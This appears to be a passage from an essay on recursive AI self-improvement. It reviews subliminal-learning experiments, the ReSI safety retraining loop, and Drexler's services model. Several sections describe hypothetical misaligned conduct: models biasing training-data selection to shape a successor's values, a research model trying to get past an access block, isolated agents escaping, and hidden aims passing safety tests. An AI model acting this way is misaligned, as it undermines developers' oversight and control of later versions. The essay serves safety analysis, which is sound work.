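In a closed loop, the models may also run the checks. Suppose version 25 and its successors have a flaw that makes them approve everything. The chance that the property survives all 50 versions is then 0.999²⁵ × 0.99²⁵, or about 0.76, and the laboratory would record 25 rounds of perfect results.

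### Changes that nobody asked for

Nobody knows the real risk per version, but training can change things it wasn't meant to change. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues found that further training can make a safe model less safe even when the people training it don't intend that. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, and some models trained on old-fashioned names for birds began to answer like someone from an earlier century.

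In those cases, the training data at least give a hint of what might go wrong. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, they give none. One model, the student, picks up a trait from another, the teacher, by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief and colleagues studied the effect in small open models:

1. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
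2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers contained the word "wolf". Afterwards, in the best conditions for that set-up, 50.4% did.

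Those conditions turned out to be narrow. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of weights, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r sets how thin the tables are, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect grew and then shrank as they raised the rank, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

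It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The 50.4% came from tests that used the same system prompt as the training. In tests without the prompt, only 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for a trait to spread, which is good news for developers. But a trait that appears only with a certain prompt is easy to miss. If a laboratory tested a model with a different prompt from the one its customers used, the results could look nearly normal even if the model had a harmful trait.

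*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect occurs because an instruction to love some animal acts like a constant push on the teacher's internal activity, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers acquires a similar push. Cancelling the push suppresses the trait. The paper found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. Results also differ between model families. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Ministral models showed essentially no effect, and the effect was much larger in Qwen models than in Gemma models.

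A laboratory that trains each new model from random weights has some protection against traits passing from one model to the next, because the new model doesn't share its predecessor's starting point and its main training changes every weight. The protection is weaker for the smaller updates between models, which often use LoRA instead of changing every weight. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

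Removing suspicious text from the training data may not help much. In step 2 above, the researchers had already removed everything that could refer to an animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived even when researchers paraphrased the teacher's text.

Most of these experiments have a weakness as evidence about successive versions of a model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers usually give the teacher its trait through an instruction, whereas an aim learned in training would be in the model's weights. One study found that teachers passed on less of a trait when they had learned it in training.

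*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also describes an earlier experiment that repeated the transfer over several rounds, with seven traits. The traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This suggests that an accidental trait would usually fade, and that developers might notice one that didn't because the writing would get worse. But a good trait that developers hope will last may fade too.

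### Whether a component favours one successor over another

The AI in Salib's paper-clip example cares about what its successor would value, and researchers who study tiling agents ask when an agent should trust its next version. The process account describes a model that picks training examples for the next model as a data-selection service with an input, an output and a score, but omits whether the model would favour one successor over another.

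An agent could influence its successor by choosing which existing examples the successor trains on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which scores each example by how well it agrees with a teacher that has a particular trait. Training a student on the best-scoring examples passes the trait on.

A slight bias in selection can add up. Suppose 10% of the examples in a training set express some attitude, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each version selects more of the examples that express its own attitudes, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 every round. After ten rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the attitude appears in about 41% of the examples. If the factor were below 1, the attitude would fade, as traits tended to do in the experiment with repeated rounds. But that experiment copied each teacher's text, and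 a step that selects for the trait could raise the factor.

This calculation does not require the model to have a plan. The model could rate familiar-sounding text more highly, as people do. An engineer who notices such a bias can hide the attitude from the selector or give the job to another model, which should stop the bias from affecting the selection. A model that cared what its successor valued might look for another way to influence it, perhaps through the tests it writes or the advice it gives. The two cases produce the same record of chosen examples until someone intervenes. An account that describes only inputs, outputs and scores gives investigators no reason to intervene in a way that would distinguish them.

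### Using the loop to improve safety

The same kind of loop can also make models safer. Each round of ReSI, Zheng and colleagues' retraining system, has three stages. ReSI first uses three automated methods to attack the model and keeps the attacks that get an unsafe answer. It then tries out different ways of training on those attacks in short, cheap runs. The best of these go on to full training, and ReSI decides whether any retrained model, M, should replace the current one, Mₜ. M has to meet three conditions:

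- attacks succeed less often against M than against Mₜ on a separate set of requests;
- C(M) ≥ C(M₀) − ε;
- F(M) ≥ F(M₀) − ε.

C is the share of harmless requests that a model fully carries out, and F is how well it follows instructions. The conditions on C and F stop ReSI from making a model safe by making it useless. M₀ is the model before the first round, and ε is a small tolerance.

Comparing each version with M₀ limits gradual loss. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point. If ReSI compared each version only with the previous one, compliance could fall by 50 points over 50 versions without breaking the rule. Because ReSI always compares with the original, the measured score can't fall by more than one point in total. The process account can therefore describe the persistence of any property that someone has chosen to measure, and a laboratory can enforce that persistence.

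Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models and then tested them with X-Teaming, an attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation and that ReSI hadn't used in training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. For comparison, they also tested four leading commercial and open models, and the most resistant, GPT-5.6-Luna, had an attack success rate of 57%. On another attack not used in training, which interferes with a model's written reasoning, success rates fell from 72–100% to 0–18%.

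It isn't clear how much of this comes from repetition. ReSI accepted one round of retraining for one model, two for two others and three for the last, after which no further candidate met its conditions. On Qwen, one of the four models, a rival training method called MAGIC did equally well against X-Teaming. Results from at most three rounds also can't show what would happen over 50. "Safety" here means refusing harmful requests under attack, so a model with a hidden aim could pass every test by refusing.

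ReSI is part of a growing body of automated alignment research. A3, another automated system, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar, then adjusts its training recipe based on the results. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it reduced X-Teaming's average success rate to about 69%. They also cite 2026 Anthropic work by Yueh-Han Chen, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner in which automated researchers developed training methods that reduce well-understood alignment failures, one failure at a time.

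"Well-understood" is an important restriction because automated research works best when researchers can measure the problem, and it would be hard to write a score for an aim nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the available checks are stronger, and these range from formal proof down to a model's evaluation of its own work. If safety research follows the same pattern, self-improvement loops will protect the properties that are easy to check and may lose the others without anyone noticing.

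ReSI's design also includes an easily overlooked safeguard. GPT-4o helps choose the training recipes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes critiques for one of the training methods, but the models they help train never take over either job. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 can therefore influence its own successor through ReSI. Zheng and colleagues suggest that later versions could also improve the rules ReSI uses to refine its recipes. The loop would then include the improvement process itself, and someone would also have to check that the rules still served their purpose.

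### Losses with no owner

One of ReSI's results shows how a process can weaken an ability that no stage was meant to preserve. After two rounds, the Ministral model's score had fallen from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. The attacks, the training and the final decision had all worked as intended, but the decision depended on measures of safety, compliance and instruction-following, none of which covers science.

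The loss was small, since five points on GPQA-Diamond is about ten questions, and Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison only once. They found it because they tested for it afterwards. If a safety property outside the three conditions declined in the same way, such as a model's willingness to report its own mistakes, it might decline again in the next round without anyone testing for it.

It would then be hard to say who was responsible for the loss. The people who ran the attacks could show that they had found real weaknesses, and the people who chose the new model could show that it had met every condition. The process account works well for assigning responsibility for a stage, but no stage covered this property. A laboratory could make one person responsible for the property, with the authority to block any version that lost it. That person would need to compare each version with the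 original, as ReSI does for compliance, because any single step might look harmless.

When the stages belong to different organisations, no manager can make that appointment. ReSI combines models from several companies with attack methods from other research groups. If a model retrained in this way had an unwanted trait that came from one company's text, that text could have passed every filter, and its author might never have known about the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions research in which a watermark, a statistical pattern added to one model's output, persisted in a student model trained on that output. Such a watermark could help an investigator find out whose text went into a model, but not whose text caused the trait.

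### When the research tool acts on other systems

Drexler separated basic technology from applications, and so judged the risk of research by what it produces. If a general model does the research, the risk also depends on how the model acts while carrying it out.

Suppose engineers ask version 4 to make their training software faster. It installs a useful program from a public website, rents more computers on the laboratory's account, and posts a question about a bug on a forum. Faster training software is basic technology, and no application exists yet, but the model has already acted on three outside systems. If one of them had blocked its access, a model trained to get past obstacles might have tried to get past the block.

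The laboratory could cut version 4 off from the internet or rely on the monitoring Drexler recommended. Either way, the laboratory has to enforce the separation, which is no longer a natural feature of research. Enforcement can fail, as it did with the supposedly isolated agents in METR's August report.

Drexler also expected strong optimisation to leave components "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This limit is weaker for a general model, because it brings skills such as writing persuasive messages and finding flaws in software to every task.

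Keeping the research sealed off may also limit what it can achieve. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research inside a data centre won't soon produce a system that is superhuman at everything. He thinks models become good at what they practise, and AI companies lack the data for them to practise most jobs. Plenty has been written about negotiation, for instance, but little of it records the steps of a real negotiation. More efficient learning can't help where no data exist, and simulations can't fully replace real data because the value of many products depends on what customers will turn out to want. Models would then improve on their tests without improving much at the work the tests are meant to measure. As evidence, he says software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

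Reed admits to making "bombastic claims", and he may underestimate how much skill carries over from one field to another. But if he is right, a laboratory that wants general abilities has to bring its customers' experience back into the research. Drexler already expected developers to pool experience from products such as self-driving cars, but he treated this as part of application development. When the same general model is both the product and the researcher, that experience changes the researcher too.

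If Reed is wrong, the sealed research could produce a very general system on its own. People would then have a dangerous product before anyone had started developing an application, the stage where Drexler expected most of the careful human guidance. In either case, the separation gives less protection than he hoped.

Reed makes an exception for programming, because code is the work itself rather than a description of it. A model can practise programming inside a data centre as well as anywhere, so it would improve fastest at programming, which is also the skill it would most need to break out.

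### No bright line

The term "recursive technology improvement" describes technology getting better and does not suggest that the technology might have aims, but Drexler's text does consider that possibility. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that an agent might best be seen as a branch off the path of automated research. A full range of services would include building dangerous agents, and he expects particular difficulty with adaptive agents that people build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money.

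He also accepts that some arrangements of stable components could behave in unexpected ways, and that services that depend closely on one another could develop risky, agent-like behaviour without anyone intending it. He thinks such problems would be easier to avoid than a self-modifying agent would be to control, since developers could notice which designs cause trouble and stop using them. That seems reasonable for sudden, obvious failures but less so for slow ones.

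Suppose the first version of a coding service works for ten minutes before it returns to its client for instructions, and each new version works for 20% longer than the last. After 20 new versions, it works alone for over six hours, and after 30, for about 40 hours. By then it might be choosing its own intermediate goals and hiring other services to reach them. No single release turned the service into an agent, so a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before would never have a clear reason to object.

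Drexler proposes combining two kinds of research. Engineers would study how to make systems stable, reliable and transparent, while other researchers would use models of agents to work out what an accidental agent might look like. He thus relies on the agent account for the warning signs that his own account lacks. A laboratory could record signs such as how long a system works without a client or how often it resumes a cancelled task, and compare each new version with the first one instead of the one before it.
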